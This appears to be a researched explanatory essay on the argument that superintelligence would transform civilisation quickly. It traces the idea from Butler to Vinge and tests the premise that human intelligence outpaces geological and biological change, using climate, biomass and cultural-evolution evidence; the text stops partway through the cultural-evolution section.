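# Superintelligence as a tipping point: the argument from how fast intelligence changes the world

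## The argument and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by technology. In the most discussed versions, the break comes with the creation of an intelligence greater than our own. One argument for the prediction starts from the history of the planet. It holds that intelligence has changed the Earth faster over ten thousand years than geology, evolution or astronomical events did over millions, and that civilisation should change faster still if machines match or exceed human intelligence.

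In 2009 GOOD magazine ran a series on the singularity by Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Roko Mijic, a Cambridge mathematics graduate. Mijic's second part, *Why the Fuss About Intelligence?*, presents the argument clearly for a general audience. He writes that people take their intelligence for granted because everyone around them has it, yet no chimpanzee has won a Nobel Prize in physics. Intelligence let humans take over a four-billion-year-old biosphere in "just a few tens of thousands of years". He describes the singularity as a second leap, like the one from wild animals to human societies but starting from humans. Mijic thinks a line of self-improving minds could probably cure every human disease, capture all the sun's energy output and colonise the galaxy at close to the speed of light. He grants that this sounds unreasonable,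 but replies that reality doesn't have to fit human ideas of what is reasonable.

Broken into steps, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence has changed the Earth faster than any other driver of change.
2. Intelligence itself was the cause of that change.
3. Machines can have as much intelligence as people, or more.
4. More intelligence brings faster change, and the change feeds on itself.

Therefore, machines with that much intelligence would transform civilisation quickly.

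A driver of change is any process that causes lasting change in a system, such as orbital cycles, volcanism, natural selection or human activity.

Mijic supports the claim about speed (premise 1) by comparing the length of the human rise with four billion years. He puts the human rise at tens of thousands of years in one paragraph and 12,000 years in another. The difference hardly matters at this scale, since 12,000 years is about one part in 330,000 of the longer period and 40,000 years is one part in 100,000. But a rate also depends on how much changed, which could be measured by land cleared, species lost or tools invented, and how humans rank against volcanoes may depend on which measure one picks.

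The gap between the two dates matters much more for the claim about cause (premise 2). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) writes that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for the last hundred thousand years. If their rapid rise began only 12,000 years ago, something has to explain why it did not begin in the 88,000 years before that. A broad definition of intelligence can hide this problem. Mijic counts every useful skill that people perform with their brains, including language and social skill. On that definition, people achieved almost everything by intelligence, so the premise is nearly true by definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define intelligence more narrowly as an agent's capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning how well it can steer the world towards what it prefers, over many kinds of problem, for the resources it spends. That definition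 leaves open how much of what humans have achieved came from the power of individual minds and how much from other causes, such as their numbers or what their ancestors taught them.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) goes through nearly the same steps as Mijic and says more about the machines (premise 3). He points out that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a constant of nature. In principle, a machine can process information at least as efficiently as a nervous system. He thinks the surest route to such a machine is to copy the brain, at the extreme by scanning one slice by slice and running a detailed model of it on a computer. He expects these machines to have large advantages, because an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one and each new copy of a machine mind could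 start with everything its predecessors knew. In 2009 he did not think superintelligence looked imminent, and he gave some weight both to its taking decades and to its taking centuries.

Premise 4 contains two claims, and a person could accept one without the other. The first is that more intelligence means faster change. Bostrom writes that human brain power is "arguably" the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops, and if he is right, more of it should speed up development. His statement is stronger than premise 2, because a cause is not always the limiting factor. Bakers make bread, but a bakery with one oven does not double its output by hiring a second baker. The second claim is the feedback. Without it, the argument still implies that civilisation would speed up, but only once, and then keep to the new pace. Bostrom treats the feedback as one type of scenario, in which the ascent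 to superintelligence takes weeks or even hours, and he thinks the transition would be pivotal even if it were gradual.

### From Butler to Vinge

People were comparing fast machines with slow nature long before computers existed. In June 1863 the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name "Cellarius". Butler compared the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and marvelled at the "gigantic strides" of machines next to the slow progress of animals and plants. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that self-regulation would be to machines what intellect had been to humans.

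In his letter to the *Press*, Butler described a slower change than the one in the modern argument. He expected humans to become the inferior race "in the course of ages", and although machines already helped to make machines, he thought they would depend on humans for their reproduction for a long time. He also saw that the change might be hard to undo. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

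The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". This is Ulam's paraphrase, and it contains nothing about intelligent machines.

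The British statistician I. J. Good applied the argument to machines in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), reasoning from evolutionary time. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. So the main difficulty, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and of a baby Newton for a little more. They could teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before, and tentatively guessed 1978 as the date. An editor of the volume cautioned that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Good gave the cycle of machines designing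 better machines the name still used for it, the "intelligence explosion", in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge connected the intelligence explosion to the comparison with human origins. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the best analogy was the evolutionary past, because people can try things out in their heads while animals mostly have to wait for natural selection.

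Vinge acknowledged the limits of this argument. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event. He also wrote that if he was wrong, improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and there would be a golden age that was also an end of progress.

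### Three predictions under one name

By the 2000s, "singularity" had several meanings. Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought and was annoyed when writers mashed them into "Singularity paste".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of accelerating change. The strong form of this view holds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given machine will arrive. A summary on LessWrong, a discussion site, reports that Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, and illustrates his view by saying that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them. The argument from intelligence doesn't require a smooth curve. Kurzweil treats machine intelligence as a point on the curve, while Mijic and Bostrom treat it as a new cause that should bend the curve when it arrives.

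Vinge's own thesis was that we cannot predict the future beyond the arrival of a superhuman mind, because knowing what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart. Anissimov, in *Singularity 101*, the opening part of the GOOD series, compares this with the way physical models break down past the event horizon of a black hole. Taken strictly, the thesis is hard to reconcile with the numbered argument, which ends by predicting that civilisation would change quickly. A milder form is compatible with the argument. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can predict its next move without playing as well as it does, but an ordinary player can still be confident of losing to it.

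The remaining school is the intelligence explosion of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Technology improves intelligence, and the improved intelligence is used to improve technology. This is the second half of premise 4, and of the three ideas it is closest to the argument from the Earth's history. But Good's loop depends only on the observation that designing machines is intellectual work. Whether the loop occurs doesn't depend on how much humans have changed the planet. The historical premises are there to show how much intelligence can do in the world once there is more of it.

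Yudkowsky thinks the modest versions of the three ideas support one another and the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the world of 2099 assumes that minds faster than ours won't change the pace of progress, and also claims to foresee what those minds will do.

### Human level, superintelligence and the tipping point

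Bostrom uses the phrase "human-level machine intelligence" without defining it. Here it means a machine, or a set of machines, that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. A collection of specialised programs could meet this standard even if none of them resembled a person.

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom's definition is a little stricter, requiring it to vastly outperform the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain". Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman" and a mind that is better in kind "strongly superhuman". He doubted that speed could make up the difference, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The distinction matters for premise 4, where "more intelligence" might mean faster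 minds, more minds, or better ones. Human history has many examples of more minds, but none so far of a human mind running a million times faster.

Climate scientists have defined "tipping point" carefully. *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008) describes it as a critical threshold at which a tiny disturbance can change the state or development of a whole system. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) emphasizes that change beyond the threshold sustains itself. This change is often abrupt and often irreversible, but the definition also allows slow and reversible cases. A later report from Global Tipping Points makes difficulty of reversal part of the definition. Together, these definitions give three tests: there must be a threshold, the change must sustain itself beyond it, and it must be hard to reverse.

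The Greenland ice sheet shows all three. As its surface melts, it sinks into warmer air, which melts it further. Past a certain point, the loss continues on its own. The ice would not return if the temperature went back to its pre-industrial level; the climate would have to become colder than that. Scientists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

Yudkowsky calls the enhancement of intelligence "a classic tipping point", because the smarter a mind gets, the more intelligence it can apply to getting smarter. Feedback alone does not meet the tests for a tipping point, however. Lenton and colleagues explain in their 2023 chapter that most amplifying loops never become strong enough to sustain themselves. Yudkowsky's threshold is that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, those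 lead to 0.81, and the run dies out after a total of ten. With 1.1, the total has no such limit, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements. An epidemic follows the same arithmetic, but its spread slows once most people have caught the disease. Lenton and colleagues hold that every self-perpetuating change meets some limit of this sort.

Writers on the singularity say less about how hard the change would be to reverse. Vinge came nearest when he argued that competition would defeat any ban, because each advance in automation gives its owner such an edge that outlawing it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. That is a reason people might fail to stop before the threshold, which is a separate question from whether they could return after crossing it.

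### What "most rapid" could mean

Premise 1 ranks intelligence as the most rapid driver of change, a phrase that can be read in at least four ways. Each reading compares intelligence with different rivals, and intelligence could rank first on one reading but not on another. The choice of reading also affects the rest of the argument. For example, if people moved more earth in a century than all the world's rivers, we would learn something striking about human digging but little about how soon a machine could invent something.

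On the peak-rate reading, only the highest momentary rate of change counts, however briefly it lasts. Intelligence is therefore compared with sudden events such as asteroid impacts and great volcanic eruptions, even if little changes for a million years afterwards.

On the ten-thousand-year reading, the drivers are ranked by how much change each has sustained over that period. A brief, violent event counts for little unless its effects are very large and lasting. Intelligence must be compared with processes that never stop, such as erosion and the slow shifts in the Earth's orbit. Mijic's figure of 12,000 years suggests that he means something like this, though he also writes of the "speed" of the takeover, which could fit either reading.

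Someone who cares about invention will prefer the design reading, on which the fastest driver of change is the one that produces new working designs most quickly. Eyes and steam engines are working designs, but a landslide is not, however much rock it moves, so natural selection is the only serious rival to intelligence. Butler made this kind of comparison when he compared the lever and the *Great Eastern* with the animal and vegetable kingdoms. The design reading is also closest to premise 4, since the feedback there comes from machines designing other machines.

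The last reading, reach, ranks drivers by how far through space their effects extend. The rivals to intelligence here are astronomical events such as exploding stars, whose light can cross a galaxy. Mijic's colonised galaxy and the self-replicating space probes that Bostrom mentions would count in favour of intelligence, but both are forecasts, and premise 1 is about what intelligence has already done.

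## Human change to the Earth compared with geological change

Premise 1 is that intelligence ranks above every other driver of change, and geology is the obvious first comparison. Volcanoes, rivers, ice sheets and slow shifts in the Earth's orbit all reshape the planet. Comparing their effects with ours requires a list of what people have changed since about 10,000 years ago, when farming was still young, and a fair way to compare human and natural rates of change. People have changed a great deal by almost any measure, but the rates are harder to compare because the result depends heavily on the period measured.

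### Land, plants and animals

Farming uses more land than any other human activity. By 2000, cropland covered about 12 per cent of the ice-free land and pasture another 22 per cent, according to estimates cited in *The Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene*. The same review cites a finding that people had altered more than three-quarters of the ice-free land biosphere by the early 2000s. This last figure is larger because it also includes land that people have changed without farming, such as inhabited woodland.

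Food production began around 11,500 years ago, but *Range Sizes of the World's Mammals, Birds, and Amphibians from the Mid-Holocene* reports that for several thousand years afterwards land use had only a limited effect on the size of species' ranges, smaller than the effect of changes in climate. Its effect became sizeable only in the last two thousand years. Since the start of the industrial era, the median species has lost an estimated 18 per cent of its range to land use and human-made climate change combined. The early part of this history is uncertain. *Mapping past human land use using archaeological data* describes the land use in current Earth system models as oversimplified, and proposes a common classification so that archaeologists can supply better evidence.

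By weight, the largest change is to plants. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) reports that people have roughly halved the mass of the world's vegetation since the first farmers, from about two trillion tonnes of dry matter to about one. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) explains that the estimate is based on a worldwide census of trees and a comparison of the plants that grow today with those the land could potentially carry. Crops offset very little of the loss, since they are only one or two per cent of living plants by mass.

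People and their livestock have largely replaced wild mammals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that livestock contain about 100 million tonnes of carbon, humans 60 million, and all wild mammals, on land and at sea, 7 million. The total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by about six-sevenths since before a wave of extinctions that removed around half of the large species between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. People contributed to those extinctions, beginning long before anyone farmed.

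Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) give newer figures, in live weight, in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where the team works, puts today's wild total at about 60 million tonnes.

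Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) extends the series back to 100,000 years ago, when land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes, nearly all of it wild. By 10,000 years ago, the total was 90 million tonnes. Researchers calculate human biomass by multiplying 7.95 billion people by an average weight of 50 kilograms, which gives 398 million tonnes. Livestock figures come from national headcounts and typical weights. Wild mammal biomass is much harder to estimate. Researchers have global population reports for only about 6 per cent of land species and use a statistical model for the rest, although that 6 per cent accounts for most of the mass. Our World in Data thinks the wild share of 5 per cent could be off by a few percentage points, but not by enough to reach 10 per cent.

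The least certain figure is the mass of wild mammals before people spread across the world. Bar-On and colleagues took theirs from a 2008 estimate and warned that such values are very hard to get right. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* reviews later evidence and argues that there were more herbivores in the past than researchers have assumed. If so, wild mammals declined even more steeply, and people increased the total mass of mammals by less than the fourfold often claimed.

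Milo (2025) estimates that the movement of human biomass has grown about 40-fold since 1850 and is now about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Over the same period, whaling and industrial fishing halved the movement of marine animals.

### Concrete, rock, nitrogen and carbon

Elhacham and colleagues compared the mass of living things with the mass of things people have made. They used yearly records of material flows since 1900 to count solid, lifeless objects still in use, such as roads, buildings and machines. In 1900, human-made mass was about 35 billion tonnes, or 3 per cent of the mass of all living things. It reached the dry weight of all life, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. Recently it has doubled about every 20 years. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes through mapping the mass of US built structures*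 notes that this growth follows world economic output almost perfectly.

Counting demolished buildings and other waste moves the crossover back to 2013, while counting the water in living things moves it forward to the 2030s. The growth itself is not in doubt, but most of the human-made mass is concrete and gravel, so it measures construction much better than invention.

These totals also leave out the soil and rock that builders and miners shift without using, and everything that dredgers move. Even so, people were adding about 30 billion tonnes of objects a year by the late 2010s. Most estimates of the sediment rivers carry to the sea are between 10 and 20 billion tonnes a year. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* cites research showing that people had become the dominant force shaping the land surface by the early twenty-first century.

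That ranking holds for the present rate, but not for the past ten thousand years as a whole. At 15 billion tonnes a year, rivers would have carried 150 trillion tonnes to the sea in that time, more than a hundred times the mass of everything people have built that is still in use. Even if waste and unrecorded digging made the human total ten times larger, rivers would still have moved more than ten times as much.

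Nitrogen is a clearer case. It makes up most of the air, but plants can use it only after it has been "fixed", or combined with other elements. Before the twentieth century, microbes fixed most of it and lightning fixed some. Then chemists learned to fix nitrogen in factories, chiefly for fertiliser. Fowler and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people were responsible for about 210 of the 413 million tonnes fixed each year. People have therefore roughly doubled one of the planet's basic chemical flows, mostly within a century.

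Burning fossil fuels releases about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. In Future Earth's *The mathematics of the Anthropocene*, a 2017 interview, the Earth system scientist Will Steffen says the rate of human carbon emissions is ten times the highest rate during the Palaeocene–Eocene thermal maximum, an abrupt natural warming about 56 million years ago. However, geologists infer the ancient rate from sediments that built up over thousands of years, so they could miss a short pulse of faster release.

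### How much of the change is recent

Most of the growth in the inventory came after 1800, in about the last 2 per cent of the past 10,000 years. According to *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere*, the human population reached one billion around 1800, two billion around 1930 and four billion around 1974. Human-made mass and the mass of mammals under human control followed a similar course.

| Quantity | Earlier amount | Recent amount | Share added since the earlier date |
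|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1 billion, about 1800 | about 8 billion | 88% |
| Mass of people and domesticated mammals | about 200 million tonnes, 1850s | about 1.1 billion tonnes | 82% |
| Human-made mass in use | about 35 billion tonnes, 1900 | about 1.1 trillion tonnes, 2020 | 97% |

Much of this change came after 1950. If human-made mass doubled every 20 years up to 2020, the total in 1950 was a little under 100 billion tonnes, so about nine-tenths of today's stock has been added since. People have also released more than four-fifths of the fossil carbon they have ever released since 1950. But hunters were already helping to kill off large mammals tens of thousands of years ago, and farmers had been clearing forests for millennia before the first factory.

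Lake and sea sediments, corals, ice cores and tree rings provide a separate check on the timing. Kuwae, Yokoyama and colleagues (2024), in *Toward defining the Anthropocene onset using a rapid increase in anthropogenic fingerprints*, searched 388 of these records from 137 sites and found 748 signs of human activity. A sign could be a new material, such as plastic, or a chemical reading outside its earlier natural range. Before 1750, the rate never exceeded about one new sign a year per hundred records. Between 1952 and 1957, it was 4.8 to 7.6. Across 13 ways of selecting the data, the sharpest rise began in 1952, give or take three years, with smaller rises around 1876 and 1935.

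Fallout from nuclear tests accounts for part of this, since it reached the whole world almost simultaneously. But when Kuwae and colleagues removed all radioactive signs, the date moved only slightly, to 1950. A more serious limitation is that the method counts new kinds of trace and abrupt shifts, so it misses steady increases in something already present. The count fell after 1957 even though human pressure on the planet did not.

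Timing also matters in a dispute among geologists about the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch in which people dominate the Earth. A working group wanted to start it in the mid-twentieth century. Geological bodies rejected the proposal, partly because farming and other human changes had begun thousands of years earlier, at different times in different places. Their decision was about a boundary in the geological timescale, and it doesn't weaken the evidence that human change surged recently. The discussion of premise 2 considers why the surge came so late in a species that had been clever for so long.

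### The Anthropocene equation

Gaffney and Steffen (2017), in *The Anthropocene equation*, tried to express the human role in a single line. They adapted a formula that the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber had published in 1999. For most of the planet's history, on their account,

dE/dt = f(A, G, I)

E is the Earth system, made up of air, oceans, ice, land and life, and dE/dt is the rate at which it changes. A is astronomical forcing, such as changes in the Earth's orbit and the sun's heat, and occasional asteroids. G is geophysical forcing, such as volcanic eruptions and colliding continents. I is the system's internal dynamics, including feedbacks and evolutionary changes like the rise of oxygen-producing bacteria. The f means only that the rate depends on the terms in brackets, because Gaffney and Steffen never write out the function.

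They then add H, for human activity, and argue that A, G and I have become so small beside it that they tend to zero. That leaves

dE/dt = f(H)

They break H down into population, consumption and the "technosphere", which is everything people have built. The technosphere depends in turn on the energy system, the political economy and knowledge, but they don't include intelligence as a separate variable.

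Gaffney told Future Earth that astronomical and geological forces have not disappeared. He and Steffen claim only that the effect of these forces is negligible compared with that of humans over such a short period.

The best-known figure from this work is that greenhouse gases have recently changed the global temperature at 170 times the natural rate. *Formally describing the Anthropocene*, a summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, where both men worked, explains the figure. Over the past 7,000 years, changes in the Earth's orbit and a few volcanoes lowered the global temperature by 0.01 °C per century. Over the past 45 years, greenhouse gases raised it at a rate of 1.7 °C per century.

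Heijungs, Boersema and Huppes (2017), in *Mathematics and the Anthropocene equation*, call the equation "sloppy, wrong and empty", although they accept that human influence now exceeds natural forces in certain respects. They object that its letters stand for nothing anyone can measure. Sea level and the oxygen in the air are quantities, but the Earth system as a whole is neither one number nor an agreed set of numbers. They also object that a variable near zero can still matter. For example, an outdoor temperature close to 0 °C determines whether the roads freeze. They suggest Gaffney and Steffen mean that the Earth system changes faster now than in the distant past mainly because H is much larger, while A, G and I are about what they were. They add that the 170 rests on a reported warming trend of 0.17 °C per decade, not on the equation.

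Globaia, which helped to illustrate the equation, accepts part of this criticism and recommends reading the equation as a concept rather than a formula for calculation. On that reading, the equation is shorthand for a conclusion that has to come from data, and the figure of 170 needs its own evidence.

The problem with the factor of 170 is that nearly all of it comes from the difference in length between the two periods. Warming at 1.7 °C per century for 45 years adds up to about 0.77 °C, and cooling at 0.01 °C per century for 7,000 years adds up to 0.7 °C. The two changes are almost the same size, but the second period is 156 times as long as the first.

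The number is still correct, because rates can be compared even when they are measured over different lengths of time. But the climate doesn't change steadily in one direction. Gaffney notes that El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, has a large effect on world temperature, but the cooling that follows cancels it within a decade or so. He argues that El Niño should therefore not count in the long-run rate. Warming and cooling also cancel each other throughout the 7,000-year baseline, so the average hides any faster changes within that period.

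### Why measured rates fall as the period grows

A person's weight can easily go up by a kilogram in a day, but most of the gain soon disappears, so nobody would expect a gain of 365 kilograms in a year. Similarly, the average rate of change of anything that fluctuates is lower over longer periods, because more of the ups and downs cancel. Geologists have long known of this effect, called time-span dependence, in the build-up of sediment, and biologists have long known of it in measured rates of evolution.

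Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling (2015), in *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record*, tested whether it also holds for temperature. From 93 publications they gathered 194 temperature changes, the oldest from 476 million years ago. For each, they noted how much the temperature changed and over how long. The geological changes covered periods from about a hundred years to more than ten million. Across that range, the rate of change, R, fell with the time span, T, roughly as

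R ∝ T^−0.90

with an uncertainty of 0.03 either way on the exponent. In other words, when the period is ten times as long, the measured rate is about eight times lower.

This result needs care because a rate is an amount divided by a time. Dividing random amounts by longer and longer times gives smaller and smaller rates, even if the amounts are unrelated to the times. Kemp and colleagues showed this by randomly reassigning their temperature changes to time spans. Rate and time span were still significantly correlated in all 10,000 trials.

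They also tested the size of the temperature change, without dividing it by the time span. Size grew with time span, but only as T^0.10. The important finding is that, in these records, a period ten times as long typically brought a change only about a quarter larger. In the shuffling check, the test for this relationship gave false alarms in about 5 per cent of trials, as it should. The relationship also held when they added random errors of up to 4 °C to the temperatures and 50 per cent to the time spans. It is consistent with the exponent of −0.90 for rates, because dividing by the time span lowers the exponent by 1.

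This is physically expected of a climate that pauses and reverses. Climate records contain fluctuations of every length, and the slower ones are stronger. Researchers use an exponent, β, to describe how quickly strength falls as frequency rises. Under standard assumptions, β is about 2h + 1, where h is the exponent for the size of change. With h at 0.10, β comes to 1.2, within the range of 0.8 to 2 that others had found in climate records. Kemp and colleagues also compared their collection with 1.6 million temperature changes computed from 27 seabed records of the last 13 million years, and the largest changes at each time span broadly matched.

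### Applying the correction to the 170

Kemp and colleagues' exponent allows a rough correction for the difference in time spans. The baseline period is about 156 times as long as the recent one (7,000 / 45), and 156 to the power 0.9 is about 94. So if temperature had behaved over the whole 7,000 years like the changes in the collection, a rate measured over 45 years would be about 94 times the rate measured over 7,000 years, even without human influence. Dividing 170 by 94 leaves a factor of about 1.8.

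Neither research team made this calculation, and 1.8 is not a reliable estimate of the human effect because it depends on the exponent. Kemp and colleagues found a slope of −0.83 for the best-known warming events, which would make the factor about 2.6.

A bigger difficulty is that their geological records are local, while the 170 concerns a global average. A warm spell in one region often coincides with a cool one in another, so the global average fluctuates less over short periods than the temperature of any single place. The correction for a global average is therefore probably smaller than 94. If the exponent were −0.5, for instance, the correction would be about 12 and the remaining factor about 14. The records are also of marked changes that researchers thought worth reporting, whereas the baseline is an average over an unusually quiet stretch. And 45 years is shorter than any geological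 period in the data, so the calculation is an extrapolation.

The correction also leaves out causes. A natural swing of 0.8 °C in 45 years would probably have reversed, but the recent warming has a known cause that is still growing, and much of the carbon dioxide responsible will stay in the air for centuries. Time-span dependence means that the figure of 170 exaggerates how much faster human change is than natural change, by an amount this method can't determine, but it gives no reason to doubt that people caused the warming.

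### Whether ancient warmings were faster

The same reasoning applies to ancient warmings. At the Permian–Triassic boundary, about 252 million years ago, the surface ocean warmed by about 10 °C in around 60,000 years. On average, that is about 42 times slower than it warmed in the half-century before Kemp and colleagues wrote. The average rate during the Palaeocene–Eocene thermal maximum was at least six times slower than the modern rate. After accounting for the different time spans, however, Kemp and colleagues conclude that warming in both events probably exceeded today's rates over periods of decades, at least intermittently.

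Nobody has observed such a burst; it is inferred from the pattern. Even the best dating can't reliably separate events less than a thousand years apart in rocks that old. The implied speeds are also very high. Taken literally, the exponent means that a change of 10 °C in 60,000 years included one of about 5 °C in 50 years, in at least some part of the ocean. Perhaps that happened, but a straight line on a graph is weak evidence for it.

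It is clearer that the slow averages in the rock record don't show that ancient warming was always slow. Anyone who defends premise 1 on the peak-rate reading, where only the fastest moment counts, can't use those averages to show that human change is the fastest. In the collection, local geological rates only rarely exceeded the global rates of the last 150 years. The few that did were all from the last 11,700 years, for which researchers can measure changes over less than 500 years. Those changes may have been unusually fast, but the same pattern would appear if fast changes were common and only recent records were detailed enough to show them.

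### Comparing equal periods

A better approach is to measure human and geological change over the same length of time, so that no correction is necessary. In 2019, the PAGES 2k Consortium, an international group of climate historians, did this for the past 2,000 years. It reconstructed global temperature from tree rings, corals, ice cores and other natural records, using seven statistical methods. For periods of 20 years and longer, the fastest warming came in the second half of the twentieth century.

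This is much stronger evidence than the figure of 170. It compares global averages over equal spans of time, and recent warming still ranks first. But it gives a ranking rather than a large multiple, and it covers only 2,000 years of a stable climate.

In 2021 Osman and colleagues combined natural records with climate models to reconstruct temperatures over the past 24,000 years in steps of 200 years. They judged both the speed and the size of modern warming unusual for the whole period. However, the time spans being compared are unequal, because rapid modern warming has lasted less than 200 years, and a 200-year step could hide an earlier burst of warming that lasted a few decades.

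Their work also raises a problem with the baseline. They found that the world had warmed by about 0.5 °C since around 9,000 years ago, where earlier reconstructions had shown a cooling. On their figures, the natural rate is about 0.006 °C per century, and the ratio of the recent rate to it is about 300 instead of 170. The natural and recent trends would then both be warming. Human influence is the same in both versions, but the ratio nearly doubles because the natural rate is so close to zero that small disagreements about it change the ratio a lot.

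### The end of the last ice age

Gaffney and Steffen's baseline starts 7,000 years ago, after the great ice sheets of North America and Europe had melted. A fairer test of the ten-thousand-year reading would include a period of significant natural change, most obviously the one from about 20,000 to 10,000 years ago.

At the start of the window, ice covered most of Canada and Scandinavia. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit then altered where and when sunlight fell. The ice began to melt, darker land and water absorbed more heat, and carbon dioxide released from the ocean into the air added to the warming. The world warmed by about 6 °C, with most estimates between 5 and 7. Sea level rose by roughly 120 metres, most of it within the window and the rest by about 7,000 years ago.

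The 6 °C of warming at the end of the ice age, spread over ten thousand years, averages 0.06 °C per century, which is six times the baseline rate in the 170-fold comparison. Recent warming is still about 28 times faster, although the difference in time span affects that figure too. People have warmed the world by about 1.4 °C since the late nineteenth century, and the sea has risen by a little over 20 centimetres since 1900. But the end of the ice age brought roughly four times as much total warming and more than five hundred times as much sea-level rise.

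The human change is unfinished. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, so the sea will go on rising for centuries because of heat already in the system, and people may yet match the end of the ice age on temperature. But premise 1 is about what intelligence has already done, and so far changes in Earth's orbit and their feedbacks have altered temperature and sea level more in a ten-thousand-year window than people have.

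Human and geological changes to the living world are closer in size. Retreating ice opened much of a continent to forest, changing land cover on a scale similar to farming. But people and their domesticated animals now make up 95 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and no shift in the Earth's orbit has ever given one species and its animals such a large share. By this measure, people have changed the living world far more than any geological process in the period.

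## Human change compared with biological evolution

The design reading of premise 1 compares intelligence with natural selection. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine reviewed evidence from anthropology, biology and history, and argue that culture, meaning whatever people learn from one another, is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution* quotes Wood's view that cultural evolution "eats genetic evolution for breakfast". Researchers who have measured the rates of cultural and biological evolution side by side report a smaller difference, and on some measures none.

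### Why learning can be faster

*The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* explains that a population can adapt genetically by drawing on differences that already exist among its members or by waiting for a useful mutation. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. A useful one spreads only because its carriers leave more descendants than their neighbours, so each test of it takes a lifetime.

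People can test an idea without building anything. Someone planning a raft, for example, can see that a stone deck would sink it. Vinge based his analogy with the evolutionary past on this ability. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that people can use it to solve many problems "thousands of times faster" than natural selection, but he gave no measurements to support the figure.

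Learned changes can also have a direction. A potter whose thin-walled pots keep cracking makes the next ones thicker, and her apprentice starts from the thicker pot. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, calls this guided variation. It is Lamarckian, after the naturalist Lamarck, who believed animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Genes don't transmit such traits, so a blacksmith's children don't inherit his muscles, though they can learn his trade.

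Ideas can also spread faster than genes because people can learn from anyone, including others of their own age, while human genes pass only from parent to child. Perreault compares this spread to an epidemic. As an illustration, suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more surviving children, and one person in a population of a million has it. Unless it dies out early by chance, it will take about 145 generations to reach half the population, or 2,900 years at 20 years a generation. If instead one person knows a useful technique, and everyone who knows it teaches one new person a year, more than half the million will know it within 20 years.

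A bad practice can also disappear without the people who follow it dying. According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), a practice can appear, combine with others and vanish several times within one person's life.

These mechanisms make fast change possible, but they don't guarantee it. Perreault notes that hunter-gatherers in northern Asia began making small stone tools called microliths about 17,000 to 18,000 years ago and were still making them more than 3,000 years later. Japanese smiths have made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. By contrast, Darwin's finches in the Galápagos Islands change measurably from one year to the next. People often punish those who break with custom, and they tend to copy the majority, so a better method may take a long time to catch on. Even successful ideas spread at very different speeds. According to *Schrödinger’s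 What is Life?*, farming and cities spread over thousands of years, while new electronic gadgets spread over months.

### A common unit for beaks and arrowheads

According to Perreault, the evidence that culture evolves faster than bodies was anecdotal before 2012. To test the idea, he collected 573 rates of change in artefacts from the archaeological literature and compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The artefacts, mostly from North America, included stone and metal points, pots, clay pipes, window glass, glass beads and the remains of houses. He left out animals in laboratories and in places that people had disturbed.

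He measured both sets in darwins, a unit of proportional change:

d = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

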